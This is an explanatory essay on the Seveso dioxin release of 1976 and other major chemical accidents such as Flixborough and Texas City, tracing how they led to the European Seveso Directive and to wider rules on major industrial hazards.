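# Seveso, Bhopal and the regulation of major chemical accidents

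## What is a major chemical accident, and which laws covered it before 1976?

Seveso is a town north of Milan, and Bhopal is the capital of the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. On 10 July 1976 a chemical reactor near Seveso released TCDD (2,3,7,8-tetrachlorodibenzo-p-dioxin), a highly toxic dioxin, over inhabited land. Nobody died immediately. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal released methyl isocyanate (MIC), a toxic and reactive liquid that evaporates easily, killing thousands of people. The European Community passed a directive on hazardous industrial sites in 1982, which soon became known as the Seveso Directive, and India, the United States and several international bodies wrote new rules after Bhopal. Italy and India both had factory laws long before these accidents, but those laws covered dangerous machines, bad air and fire, and only rarely a single large release that could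 reach the surrounding streets.

### Hazard, risk and quantity

*Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), the current version of the European Union's Seveso law, defines a major accident as an occurrence such as a major emission, fire or explosion that results from uncontrolled developments at a site the directive covers and leads to serious danger to human health or the environment. The danger may be immediate or delayed, inside or outside the site, and an event can qualify even if nobody dies.

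A hazard is something able to cause harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, though the directive uses "risk" more narrowly, for the likelihood of a specified effect within a specified period. If the valves on a chlorine tank corrode over ten years, the hazard stays the same but the risk goes up.

Most major accidents begin with a loss of containment, the engineers' term for material escaping from the pipes and vessels that should hold it. A flammable liquid that escapes hot and under pressure can form a cloud of vapour that explodes if a spark ignites it. A toxic gas can cause harm without igniting if the wind carries it to people.

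A runaway reaction is one way to lose containment. Many industrial reactions give off heat, which a cooling system has to carry away. Reaction rates climb steeply with temperature (a common rule of thumb is a doubling for every 10°C), while the heat that a cooling jacket removes rises only in proportion to the temperature gap between reactor and coolant. If a reactor runs 20°C hotter than its coolant, with heating and cooling in balance, and then warms by another 10°C, heat production doubles but cooling rises by only half. The surplus heats the mixture further, which speeds up the reaction again, until the reactants run out or the vessel vents or bursts. Large vessels are at greater risk than small ones because heat production grows with volume and cooling with surface area, so a reaction that is easy to control in a flask may run away in a tank. *Review of global process safety regulations*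 (Besserman and Mentzer, 2017) describes an accident at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, which made a gasoline additive. A reactor's cooling failed there in December 2007, and the explosion killed four people and injured 32.

The quantity of hazardous substances on site limits how bad an accident can be, because a plant cannot release more than it holds or can make. How close an accident comes to that worst case depends on factors such as the wind, the time of day and how quickly someone closes a valve. Quantity is also practical for lawmakers to use, because an inspector can measure it, whereas the probability that a vessel will fail can only be estimated. The European Union's present rules therefore start from threshold quantities. For substances in the most acutely toxic category, 5 tonnes bring a site into the lower tier of duties and 20 tonnes into the upper tier. The total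 includes substances that a process might foreseeably generate when it goes out of control. This matters for a plant like the one near Seveso, which kept no stock of TCDD but produced it as an unwanted by-product.

A good record on workplace injuries is a poor guide to the risk of a major accident. On 23 March 2005, at BP's refinery in Texas City, contract workers returned to their temporary trailers from a lunch celebrating their excellent personal injury record (Insurance Journal, 2012). Shortly afterwards, an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. During the start-up of one unit, the level controls had not worked properly, and liquid had risen to about 98 feet in a tower where it should have stood at 9 feet at most. The liquid poured out through the relief system, and the vapour exploded.

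The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the federal body that investigates chemical accidents, found that managers at BP's Texas City refinery had concentrated on personal safety and put very little emphasis on process safety, meaning the prevention of releases, fires and explosions, according to its *Recommendations Status Change Summary*. Workers had died at the refinery in earlier accidents, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. But BP judged the refinery's safety by injuries to individuals from slips, falls and vehicles. The federal workplace inspectorate also gave priority to sites with high injury rates, and had made one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998.

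A plant with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe each year has a 99 per cent chance of getting through a decade without one. Its injury figures for that decade can therefore be a good measure of minor accidents, such as falls and cut hands, without showing the risk of a catastrophe.

### Three ways to regulate

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. Technology-based regulation prescribes equipment or steps, such as a relief valve of a stated size on every pressure vessel. Performance-based regulation sets an outcome, such as a maximum gas concentration at the site boundary, and lets the firm decide how to achieve it. Management-based regulation requires the firm to analyse its own hazards and plan controls, and in most versions to carry out the plan.

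According to Coglianese and Lazer, the type of rule that works best depends on how cheaply a government can measure the outcome and how similar the regulated firms are. Steam boilers are much alike and change slowly, so a rule about boiler fittings can suit nearly all of them. Chimney smoke can be measured, so a government can enforce a limit on it. Major accidents are harder to regulate in these ways because chemical processes differ between plants and change over time, and an accident will probably not happen in a given year whatever the firm does. Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case for management-based rules in these conditions, since the firm knows its own process far better than any official can.

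A firm may write a good plan and never act on it. Coglianese and Lazer model this risk by comparing what planning costs the firm with what the firm expects to gain from acting on the plan. Sometimes a firm would not have looked for improvements on its own, but once it looks, it finds that they pay for themselves. A duty to plan is then enough. Massachusetts used this theory as the basis for its law on reducing the use of toxic chemicals. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, though the law did not require them to. In other cases the plan costs the firm more than it saves, and the regulator has to enforce both the planning and the follow-through. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common situation. Precautions against a rare disaster, whose victims may live outside the site, seem to fall into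 this category.

### The law before 1976

Factory legislation was the oldest form of control, and in Britain it mostly prescribed equipment. *Risk, Responsibility and Robens* (Sirrs, 2016) describes five separate Acts for particular industries and almost five hundred detailed regulations, on everything from lead to lighting. Some 8 million workers, nearly a third of the working population, still had no statutory protection, and the public had only incidental protection. In May 1975 Harold Walker, a junior employment minister, told the House of Commons that the Factories Act applied only to factories and protected only the people who worked in them (Hansard, 1975). Inspectors might therefore have jurisdiction over a very small part of a huge installation, but not over the storage tanks next door.

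Laws that covered only harm inside the workplace could leave out even mass deaths among the public. In October 1966 a coal-mine spoil heap collapsed onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them schoolchildren. Mining law required managers to report accidents that injured mine employees. Sirrs notes that because no miner was hurt that day, the colliery manager had no legal duty to report any of the casualties.

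American workplace law came later and was also largely limited to protecting workers. States had their own safety programmes, but Besserman and Mentzer judge that they administered them poorly and with inconsistent results. In 1970 Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to set standards and inspect workplaces. OSHA's first standards, issued in 1971 to protect employees, drew heavily on existing industry codes, including detailed ones for tanks of flammable liquid. Italy's general decree of 1955 on preventing accidents at work also protected workers. India's Factories Act of 1948 covered health, safety and welfare, including precautions against dangerous fumes and explosive gas, but only inside registered factories.

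Explosives were the main exception. Britain had licensed factories making gunpowder and other explosives since the Explosives Act of 1875, according to the website History of Occupational Safety and Health. The Act also protected neighbours by prescribing distances between explosives and other buildings, so it came close to a major-accident law for one class of substance. India's Explosives Act of 1884 and Petroleum Act of 1934 also worked through licences. Italy regulated explosives under its public-security law of 1931, and a US federal statute of 1970 required explosives manufacturers and dealers to hold licences and provided for storage rules.

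A law that licenses only named substances does not cover any others. By 1974 Britain had added separate Acts for petroleum, celluloid and fumigation with hydrogen cyanide, all listed in a ministerial answer that July in Hansard (1974). Walker told the Commons that the petroleum licence, under a 1928 Act, had been the only real control on bulk storage, and that it did not cover many hazardous substances that firms might hold in worrying quantities.

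Even where licensing applied, it could fail badly. The Nypro chemical works at Flixborough in eastern England exploded in June 1974. The court of inquiry's figures, in the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), add up to about 434,000 gallons of cyclohexane, naphtha, toluene, benzene and gasoline on site. The local authority had issued licences for only 8,500 gallons. The court said the missing licences had no effect on the disaster, but it called a system that could lead to such results "clearly useless".

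Air-pollution laws addressed risks to people outside a plant, but mainly those from its routine emissions. Britain's Alkali Act of 1906 required chemical works to use the best practicable means of preventing the escape of noxious gases. Italy's anti-smog law of 1966 required industrial plants to limit emissions of smoke, gas and dust as far as technology allowed. In the United States, the Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the new Environmental Protection Agency power to set emission standards for hazardous pollutants. India had no national air-pollution statute until 1981. None of these laws required a plant's owner to work out what would happen if a vessel burst, even though a plant that met its emission limits could still hold enough material in one vessel to poison a district.

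The remaining safeguard was land-use planning, which could keep people away from storage tanks. Since 1972, British planning authorities had been able to consult the Factory Inspectorate on public safety before granting permission for a plant, and they had powers to discontinue an existing use of land, as a minister reminded Parliament in May 1975 (Hansard, 1975). The effect depended on how councils used these powers. Sir Bernard Braine, the MP for Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, told the Commons that 31,500 people there shared 4,400 acres with the country's largest methane storage plant and up to 121 million gallons of other flammable and toxic material. Successive governments had nonetheless allowed two more oil refineries. Braine was arguing for his constituents, but Walker did not dispute the figures, and one of the refinery permissions was already under official review.

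Italy had a rule that looks stronger on paper. Its consolidated health law of 1934 divided unhealthy industries into two classes and required those in the first to be in open country, away from houses, unless the owner could show that new methods or special precautions made the works harmless to neighbours. The law classified works by type of industry and did not require anyone to study what a failed reaction might release. After Seveso, a parliamentary commission examined both the accident and the country's controls on the chemical industry, according to the handbook *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*. Indian states could require prior permission for a factory's site under the 1948 Act. In the United States, zoning was a local matter, and some places had none. Besserman and Mentzer blame a lack of zoning for part of the damage as late as 2013, when ammonium nitrate exploded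 at a fertiliser company in West, Texas, and killed 15 people.

Britain also split the controls among ministries. In June 1974 an MP asked who supervised hazardous industrial processes in the public interest. According to Hansard (1974), the prime minister replied that the Home Secretary was responsible for explosives and petroleum, the Environment Secretary for pollution, the Energy Secretary for nuclear and mining processes, and the Employment Secretary for all other processes so far as they affected workers "within a plant".

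The Health and Safety at Work Act, which Parliament passed in the summer of 1974, was the first general British statute to extend employers' safety duties beyond their own workers to the public outside the site. It also put the inspectorates under one commission. A blog post from the University of Reading, *Conference presentations next week*, attributes the duty to the public partly to Flixborough. Flixborough can explain only a small part of it, because the committee whose report led to the Act had already been asked in 1970 to consider protection of the public.

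The duty was general, with no list of dangerous sites and no threshold quantities. In May 1975 an expert committee was still working out what should count as a major hazard. Walker told the Commons that some large storage sites had never been subject to general inspection under the earlier laws, so the full extent of the problems there was unknown. Officials were only then arranging to identify these sites.

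## What happened at Seveso, and who already knew the reaction was dangerous?

The chemical plant that contaminated Seveso stood in the neighbouring town of Meda, where its owner, ICMESA, began making synthetic fragrances in 1946. According to Hailwood (2016), in *Seveso*, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche gained control of ICMESA when it bought the company's Swiss parent, Givaudan, in 1963. By 1969 ICMESA was also making trichlorophenol, an ingredient of the disinfectant in Roche's medicinal soaps. De Marchi, Funtowicz and Ravetz, in *Seveso*, report that the mayor recalled only occasional complaints from neighbours in thirty years, all about unpleasant smells. Neither the neighbours nor the local and regional authorities suspected that the factory was dangerous.

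### A batch left over the weekend

ICMESA made trichlorophenol in batches in a stirred 10,000-litre reactor. Each batch used 2 tonnes of tetrachlorobenzene and 1 tonne of caustic soda, with about 3.2 tonnes of ethylene glycol and 0.6 tonnes of xylene as solvents (Gustin, 2001, *How the study of accident case histories can prevent runaway reaction accidents*). At around 150 to 170°C, the caustic soda turned the tetrachlorobenzene into a salt, sodium trichlorophenate, while water and xylene boiled off. Workers then distilled off the glycol under vacuum, cooled the mixture with a large excess of cold water, and used acid to turn the salt into trichlorophenol.

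ICMESA had changed Givaudan's original process in two ways. It used a much stronger mix of caustic soda (31.6 per cent instead of 17.5), and it distilled before adding the acid instead of afterwards. Both changes kept caustic soda and hot glycol together for longer. Glycol was the solvent, but it also reacts with caustic soda, and at high temperatures the products decompose and give off heat and hydrogen.

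The plant did not run at weekends. When the shift ended early on Saturday 10 July 1976, the workers had distilled off only about 15 per cent of the glycol. ICMESA's written procedure allowed them to stop before distilling any glycol, or after distilling all of it and cooling the batch with water, but not in between. They shut off the steam and the stirrer and left the reactor without cooling. Gustin says they wanted to keep the mixture warm so it would not crystallise before Monday. Published accounts disagree about its temperature. Hailwood gives 158°C in one place and 185°C in another.

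Both figures lie well below the 220°C or so at which the mixture begins to heat itself rapidly, and for some years engineers could not explain how it reached that temperature. In 1981 T. G. Theofanous proposed an explanation, which Hailwood summarises. The batch filled only a little over a third of the reactor, and superheated steam had heated the bare wall above the liquid to about 300°C. With the stirrer off, heat radiating from the wall collected in a thin layer at the liquid's surface. Experiments showed that such a layer could reach 220 to 230°C, enough to start the runaway reaction.

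Gustin thinks no extra heat was needed. In his account, the compounds of glycol and caustic soda decompose autocatalytically, meaning the decomposition produces substances that speed it up. The decomposition may have been under way at 160 or 170°C and accelerated after some hours. Laboratory samples held at 190°C behaved like this, though only after a long delay.

At about 12:37, the pressure broke the reactor's bursting disc, a plate made to give way at a set pressure. *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains that ICMESA had chosen the disc to guard against excess pressure from the compressed air that moved materials into the reactor, not against a runaway reaction. A disc set to break at a lower pressure would have opened while the mixture was cooler and less hazardous. The disc's manufacturer had recommended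 a second vessel to catch toxic material, but ICMESA had not fitted one, so the vent discharged through the roof into the open air.

Maintenance workers heard whistling and saw a dense white cloud rise and drift off the site. The release lasted about twenty minutes. One worker, Carlo Galante, went into the building protected only by a mask and opened the cooling valve, which limited the release, according to il Giornale's *Cinquant'anni dal disastro di Seveso* (2026).

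### How much TCDD escaped

TCDD forms when two molecules of sodium trichlorophenate join and release salt. This happens mainly at high temperature, so a normal batch produced little TCDD. ICMESA relied on careful temperature control to keep the amount low, but it had no such control in a runaway reaction.

Nobody measured the cloud as it passed, so every figure for the TCDD in it is a later estimate. The European Food Safety Authority's *Risk for animal and human health related to the presence of dioxins* gives up to 30 kg. *Mortality and cancer incidence in a population exposed to TCDD*, the newest long-term health study, by Consonni, Rognoni and colleagues, gives more than 34 kg. Gustin gives about 2 kg, but he also puts the TCDD content of the released mixture at 3,500 parts per million. Between 5 and 6 tonnes of mixture remained in the reactor after the distillation, so that concentration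 implies nearly 20 kg. A European Commission bulletin (2016) gives six tonnes of TCDD, which cannot be right because the whole charge weighed less than seven tonnes. The writer probably confused the TCDD with the mixture that contained it.

Soil measurements do not establish how much TCDD was released. The authorities divided the land into three zones by the amount of TCDD in the soil. Zone A had more than 50 micrograms per square metre and covered about 100 hectares, with 736 residents. Zone B had 5 to 50 micrograms per square metre over 200 hectares, with about 4,700 residents. Zone R had less than 5 micrograms per square metre over 1,400 hectares, with 31,800 residents. Multiplying each area by its upper limit gives at most 100 grams for zone B and 70 grams for zone R. Any estimate in kilograms therefore depends on how much fell in zone A, which had no upper limit, and how much never reached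 the sampled soil.

### Sixteen days to the evacuation

A foreman telephoned the deputy head of production at around 1 p.m. on the Saturday. The deputy head arrived ten minutes later, looked around the outside of the plant and noticed nothing unusual. At 7 p.m. he told the factory porter to contact the public health officer for Seveso and Meda, who was away, and nobody could identify the officer's deputy. The carabinieri, Italy's military police, learned of the accident at 8 p.m. On Sunday afternoon ICMESA's representatives called on the two mayors and asked them to warn people not to touch or eat local fruit and vegetables, but according to De Marchi and colleagues the company denied knowing which toxic substances were involved.

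Redaelli (2026), in *La diossina e Seveso*, reports that Givaudan's own analyses had confirmed the release of TCDD by 14 or 15 July. On 15 July the mayors marked out a danger zone and banned people from eating produce from it. Two days later the head of the provincial chemical laboratory collected grass and soil for testing. By then leaves were withering, birds and farmyard animals were dying, and children had sore eyes and burns on their skin.

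Sources disagree about when the company told the authorities. Redaelli says 19 July, De Marchi and colleagues say it was ten days after the release, and Consonni and colleagues say 23 July. The chemical pathologist Alastair Hay cites a letter to the local health officer dated 23 July, which may explain the last date if the company had already given the news less formally. Even if the earliest date is right, the authorities went four or five days without a fact that Givaudan had already established.

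By 21 July it was clear that the contamination extended into two more towns, Cesano Maderno and Desio. Experts from Coalite, BASF, Philips-Duphar, Chemie Linz and Dow, which had all had dioxin accidents, advised evacuation. The first 208 people left their homes on 26 July, sixteen days after the release. Hailwood puts the eventual total at 736, the whole population of zone A.

Magistrates closed the site within eight days of the accident. On the twelfth day the police arrested ICMESA's technical director at a works meeting, along with its director of production, whom terrorists murdered four years later. The criminal courts eventually gave the managers light sentences and none went to prison, according to Avvenire's *Mattarella a Seveso* (2026). The civil courts recognised, for the first time in Italy, a right to compensation for the psychological trauma and distress that residents had suffered.

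How far the company deliberately hid the dioxin is still disputed. President Sergio Mattarella, speaking at Seveso on the fiftieth anniversary, said that its managers had first kept quiet about the dioxin, then concealed it, then played it down. De Marchi and colleagues are less critical. They accept that information came more slowly than people wanted, but note that the authorities never had to use legal force to get it. The interval between Givaudan's analysis and its confirmation to the authorities supports Mattarella on the delay, but does not show the motive.

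### Injuries and long-term health

HSE attributes no human deaths to TCDD from the accident. The first definite illness was chloracne, a severe form of acne that chlorinated chemicals cause. Consonni and colleagues count 180 cases; *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* reports about 200 among children alone, who recovered without treatment. Thousands of animals died, and the authorities slaughtered many thousands more to keep TCDD out of the food chain.

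Fear of birth defects also caused harm. Abortion was then illegal in Italy, but TGCOM24's *Cinquanta anni dal disastro ambientale di Seveso, l'ex sindaco Cassina* (2026) reports that the government made a special exception for women in the area who feared for the fetus. HSE records that 26 exposed women had abortions.

The authorities extended health monitoring to eleven municipalities, and researchers have followed the population ever since. Consonni and colleagues studied 218,682 people who lived in those municipalities on the day of the accident. They compared death and cancer rates in zones A, B and R with those in nearby uncontaminated districts up to the end of 2013, adjusting for age, sex and calendar period. They traced more than 98 per cent of the people in every zone.

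Over the whole period they found no general rise in deaths or cancer, but they did find increases in particular diseases. In the first decade, men in zone A died of heart and circulatory disease at twice the reference rate, based on 17 deaths (95 per cent confidence interval 1.24 to 3.23). Women in the contaminated zones died of diabetes more often, and the excess was larger in the more contaminated zones. Some cancers of the blood and lymphatic system were also more common. Women in zone B had about five times the reference rate of multiple myeloma in the second decade, based on four cases (interval 1.82 to 14.2). Men in zone R had twice the reference rate of leukaemia after thirty years, based on 23 cases.

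These results need to be interpreted with care. Two sexes, three zones and four periods make 24 comparisons for each disease, and about one 95 per cent interval in twenty misses the true value by chance. Several of the increases appeared in zones B or R but not in zone A, though zone A was so small that a real effect there could easily have been missed. *Dioxin Revisited* lists the small number of highly exposed people as a main limitation of the Seveso data. A home address also does not always show how much TCDD someone took in. In Polo, a district of Meda officially in zone R, 2.5 per cent of children had chloracne, against 0.5 per cent in zone B, which was supposedly more contaminated. The 180 people with chloracne, whose exposure is in little doubt, have had fewer deaths and cancers than the reference rates predict, though they were mostly young and only four had died.

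The most disputed result has been for all cancers combined. *TCDD and cancer*, a critical review, reports that zone A had 16 cancer deaths up to 1991, against 23.3 expected, and 42 up to 2001, against 40.8 expected. Taken alone, the later decade looks like an increase of almost half, but the review attributes this to the total returning to its expected level after a low early count that was due to chance. If the late deaths had been the start of a delayed rise in cancer, the follow-up to 2013 should have found more cases, but it found no overall increase in new cancers.

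The increase in blood and lymphatic cancers is harder to dismiss. In their 25-year study, *Mortality in a population exposed to dioxin after the Seveso, Italy, accident*, Consonni, Pesatori and colleagues reported 28 deaths from these cancers in zone B, 1.59 times the reference rate (interval 1.09 to 2.33). The increase also appears in the newest follow-up, though less clearly, and workers exposed to dioxins in other countries have also had more non-Hodgkin's lymphoma.

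Blood samples offer a better measure of exposure than addresses. Researchers froze the leftovers of samples taken soon after the accident, and from 1988 laboratories could measure TCDD in samples that small. The Seveso Women's Health Study, which follows 981 women using these samples, has linked higher TCDD in the blood with more cancer overall, more breast cancer and more cardiovascular disease. Another study, of 450 families, found that men with more TCDD in their blood fathered a smaller share of boys. The evidence makes some lasting harm likely, but it does not support any estimate of how many people the accident eventually killed.

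### Earlier accidents and published warnings

By 1976 at least five other companies had had accidents with trichlorophenol that made workers ill. De Marchi and colleagues list Monsanto in the United States (1949), BASF in Germany (1953), Dow Chemical in the United States (1960), Philips-Duphar in the Netherlands (1963) and Coalite in England (1968). Not all of these companies used ICMESA's process. Gustin counts four incidents before Seveso in an older version, which ran under pressure with methanol as the solvent. ICMESA could have learned from an accident in the older process that trichlorophenol plants can produce TCDD, but not much about how a mixture with glycol behaves.

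The companies' later actions suggest that they took the danger seriously. BASF stopped making trichlorophenol at the site. Philips-Duphar closed its plant, took it apart, encased the pieces in concrete and sank them in the Atlantic. Coalite took similar steps at its works near Bolsover. Dow built new installations and enclosed the reactor in a second vessel to catch and cool anything that escaped. De Marchi and colleagues think that a vessel like Dow's would probably have prevented the Seveso disaster.

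Outsiders could learn about only some of these accidents. The doctors W. F. Ashe and R. R. Suskind reported on Monsanto's sick workers in December 1949, but in an internal company document. Dow's second vessel may have been just as hard to find out about, since De Marchi and colleagues rely on a description published in 1989. The BASF accident of 1953 was the background to two articles on chloracne by P. J. Goldmann, published in German medical journals only in 1972 and 1973. L. M. Dalderup published two articles on the Philips-Duphar plant in a Dutch medical journal in 1974, about how to demolish contaminated buildings safely.

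The most useful warning for a chemist came after the Coalite accident, when M. H. Milnes published "Formation of 2,3,7,8-tetrachlorodibenzodioxin by thermal decomposition of sodium trichlorophenate" in the widely read journal *Nature* in 1971. ICMESA's reactor contained this salt on the morning of the Seveso accident, and anyone who read even the paper's title could learn that overheating it produces TCDD. Two years later, in the *British Journal of Industrial Medicine*, G. May described chloracne from the accidental production of TCDD. J. Kimmig and K. H. Schulz had already linked chloracne to this family of chemicals in German journals in 1957.

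ICMESA would have known that TCDD was a danger even without the literature, because its temperature control was meant to prevent TCDD from forming. But nobody had told the public authorities what the plant made or how ICMESA had changed the process, and people living nearby had no right to such information until the later Directive.

### What nobody had explained

The danger of heating glycol with caustic soda was also on record, though in chemistry papers that few plant managers would have had reason to read. Gustin traces it to 1859, when the chemist Wurtz heated glycol to 250°C with potassium hydroxide, a close relative of caustic soda, and obtained hydrogen. In 1904 Nef got hydrogen from glycol and caustic soda at 230 to 284°C. HSE says that ICMESA knew about the main heat-producing reaction. The company had no explanation for how a batch with the steam turned off could reach such temperatures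 on its own. The Italian prosecution documents stated that the reactor had never before been left in that condition, and nobody disputed this.

Whether ICMESA could have discovered the danger in advance depends on what caused the slow heating. If Gustin is right, the mixture itself was unstable, and a laboratory could have tested for this by keeping a sample at the process temperature for a whole weekend. He treats the failure to do so as the central lesson of the accident. If Theofanous is right, the same test might have found nothing, because a laboratory flask has no 300°C wall above the sample. In that case, only someone who studied the full-sized reactor, half empty and with its stirrer off, would have seen the problem.

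ICMESA could have prevented the disaster without knowing what heated the mixture. Its procedure forbade stopping a batch partway through the distillation. Hailwood argues that managers should have expected someone to do so eventually, because shifts ended whether or not a batch was finished. A second vessel on the vent would also have caught most of the release.

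## How did a series of accidents become a European directive?

European officials were already discussing common rules for hazardous plants when the ICMESA reactor vented in July 1976. According to De Marchi and colleagues, the first urgent talks followed the Flixborough explosion two years earlier. At the time, each country in the European Community had its own rules on industrial safety, and only some required manufacturers to submit a safety report.

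### Flixborough and Beek

The Nypro works at Flixborough made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. In one stage, cyclohexane at about 155°C flowed under pressure through six linked reactors, each a little lower than the last, while compressed air oxidised part of it. In the spring of 1974 workers found a crack about six feet long in the fifth reactor. The managers decided to remove that reactor and join the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe.

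The openings on the reactors were 28 inches wide, but the workshop had only 20-inch pipe. The sixth reactor stood lower than the fourth, so the fitters built the pipe with a kink, attached it with a flexible joint at each end, and rested it on scaffolding. Nobody calculated whether the joints could take the strain, and the only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The post of works engineer had been vacant since January, and no senior manager on the site was a mechanical engineer.

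The pipe held for two months. On Saturday 1 June, while the plant was starting up after a shutdown, a large amount of cyclohexane escaped and formed a cloud, which exploded. Twenty-eight people died, 18 of them in the control room. The explosion damaged 1,821 houses, shops and factories (Williams 1992). Many more people would probably have died on a weekday, when the offices were full.

The court of inquiry blamed the temporary pipe. Some engineers thought a smaller pipe nearby had failed first, and the dispute went on for decades. In both accounts, a single large leak was enough to destroy the plant. The local council had not recognised the hazard and had approved the works without asking the Factory Inspectorate for advice.

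In 1975 an explosion at DSM's chemical works in Beek, in the south of the Netherlands, killed 14 workers. DSM had designed the cyclohexane process at Flixborough and owned part of Nypro. All 42 people who died in the two accidents were on site.

### The Robens Report

Most of the weaknesses in British law that Flixborough exposed had already been described in print. The report that led to the Health and Safety at Work Act, by a committee under Lord Robens, was published on 19 July 1972, and the employment secretary announced it to the Commons the same day (Hansard, 1972).

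In *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), the Robens committee described an "invisible ring-fence" around the safety system that left the public outside. Experts had told the committee that several places held enough explosive or flammable material for a single failure of control to cause a disaster. The Chief Inspector of Factories had similarly warned in his annual report for 1967 that firms were storing hazardous materials by the thousand tons.

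The committee doubted that planning controls could deal with major hazards. A firm could replace a harmless process with a dangerous one in the same building, often without planning permission and usually without telling the Factory Inspectorate. Many councils lacked the expertise to spot a dangerous proposal. Some also depended on the firm for jobs, which could make them reluctant to impose conditions.

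Robens and his colleagues also described a "jurisdictional log-jam" in Whitehall. Neither the Home Office nor the Department of Employment could write comprehensive rules for dangerous substances without intruding on the other's responsibilities. Officials from the departments concerned had been reviewing the problem since 1968.

The committee wanted a single safety authority, with a special unit of inspectors for large-scale hazards and licences for sites such as bulk stores of dangerous chemicals. It also wanted councils to have a legal duty to consider public safety in planning decisions. Early in 1972, the Department of the Environment had already sent councils a list of hazardous substances, with the quantities above which they should consult the Factory Inspectorate. This was an early use of threshold quantities, but the list was only advisory and did not address existing plants.

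### The Advisory Committee on Major Hazards

After Flixborough, the new Health and Safety Commission set up an Advisory Committee on Major Hazards. In May 1975 a minister presented the committee to Parliament as a response to the explosion (Hansard, 1975). *Reflections on Robens* (Myers, 2022) traces it instead to the Robens Report and treats Flixborough as further encouragement. Both accounts are partly right. Robens had recommended a standing committee, but only on explosive and flammable substances. The new committee's terms of reference covered any non-nuclear installation that could present a major hazard to employees, the public or the environment (Hansard, 1974).

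The committee's members included many safety specialists from the nuclear industry and from the chemical company ICI. It published its first report in March 1976, four months before Seveso. The report proposed that companies be required to notify the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) of any site holding more than a threshold quantity of flammable or toxic material. They would also survey their own hazards and tell HSE how they controlled them. For toxic substances, the committee set the threshold by comparison with chlorine.

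HSE could then demand a fuller assessment of the plant's design, operation and management from sites with high risks or new technology. A very few sites might need a licence. The company would remain responsible for safety, even with a licence.

Some critics thought this excessive. They argued that companies already had every reason to prevent an explosion that could kill many people, because it would usually destroy an expensive plant as well. In its second report, in 1979, the committee accepted that the best-run companies achieved high standards. But it argued that where the risk was high, companies should have to prove to the community, and not only to themselves, that their plants were safe.

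According to Barrell's *Assessment of Chemical Plant for the Proposed Hazardous Installations (Notification and Survey)*, British draft regulations based on the first report appeared in a consultative document in 1978. The notification rules did not take effect until 1983.

### German and Dutch reforms

West Germany moved faster, and its Hazardous Incidents Ordinance of 1980 required operators to have a strict scheme for preventing accidents and limiting their effects. Germany's Federal Environment Agency attributes the ordinance to accidents such as Seveso.

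In the Netherlands, the accident at Beek was the main impetus for change. Municipalities near Beek and around the port of Rotterdam reorganised, and studies there calculated the risks from local industry. An act of 1980 on working conditions then covered risks to workers, and an act of 1985 set out who was responsible for preventing disasters. The Dutch government generally supported the European directive, but it had to revise its new rules to fit, because they defined dangerous sites and calculated risk differently. Dutch employers worried that they would have to write two sets of reports.

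### Six years of negotiation

A directive sets out what member states' laws must achieve and leaves the states to write those laws. The European Commission proposes it, the European Parliament and the Economic and Social Committee give opinions, and the Council, made up of national ministers, decides.

Straight after Seveso, members of the European Parliament pressed the responsible commissioner, Carlo Scarascia Mugnozza, for a register that would let authorities assess and monitor industrial risks. In May 1978, nearly two years after the accident, a British minister told the Commons that the draft was still under informal discussion (Hansard, 1978). The Commission made its formal proposal in July 1979. The European Parliament pressed again after an accident that year killed eight workers at Velbert in West Germany. The two advisory opinions followed in 1980, and the Council adopted the directive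 on 24 June 1982.

Half of the six years between the Seveso accident and the directive passed before there was a formal proposal. De Marchi and colleagues blame technical and political problems that required long consultations, but do not say which mattered most. The drafters had considerable technical work to do in agreeing which substances and quantities would count. The treaty articles behind the directive also required a unanimous Council, so any government could block it. But Britain took about seven years to turn its own committee's first report into notification rules, so international bargaining cannot explain all of the delay.

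The common market gave the Community a reason to act and a legal basis. In 1979 the Commission argued that differences between national safety rules could affect product prices. A company in a country with strict rules might have to pay for precautions that a competitor across the border could avoid. The affected industries were closely involved in drafting the directive.

In the preamble to the *Council Directive on the major-accident hazards of certain industrial activities* (1982), the Council of the European Communities likewise warned of unequal conditions of competition. This is weak evidence of ministers' priorities, because the preamble had to refer to the market. The treaty gave the Community no specific power over major accidents at the time, so the Council relied on Article 100, which allowed it to harmonise national laws that directly affected the common market. For the parts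 of the directive that went beyond this, it used Article 235, a general reserve power. Member states could still set stricter rules, so the directive created a common minimum but left some differences in cost.

Informing the public was the directive's most disputed requirement. Under Article 8, member states had to ensure that people at risk from a major accident knew about the safety measures and what to do in an emergency. De Marchi and colleagues report strong resistance to the article and long delays in carrying it out. Authorities that had dealt only with companies would need new powers and staff to deal with residents as well.

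The duty was also narrower than a right to see a company's safety documents. De Marchi and colleagues call it a "need to know" principle, under which the authorities decide what people need to know. The Council balanced it with a confidentiality rule. Officials could use information from companies only for the purpose for which they had requested it, and generally could not disclose what they received from the Commission. Britain's 1974 Act had already taken account of people outside a plant, so De Marchi and colleagues overstate the novelty of Article 8 when they call it the first European safety law to do so. Their claim that no earlier Community law had included the need-to-know principle is better supported.

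*A moral paradox*, a section of the same chapter, considers what would have happened if the directive had been in force in July 1976. It argues that if the accident had still occurred, the authorities would probably have identified the dioxin sooner and evacuated people faster. Residents would probably not have suffered less from the sight of dying animals or the stigma attached to their town. The section also warns that a company that had complied with every rule might have denied liability, and Seveso might never have received the quick compensation that helped it recover.

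### How much was due to Seveso?

According to the Institute for European Environmental Policy's guide *Major accident hazards* (2022), the accident at Seveso "prompted the Community to legislate". Several facts support this. Members of the European Parliament demanded action immediately after the accident, and the Commission produced its proposal only after it. Seveso also received far more international press coverage than the other accidents and became a cause for Europe's growing environmental movement. The directive's popular name reflects this attention, though Seveso residents complained to Brussels that it was insulting.

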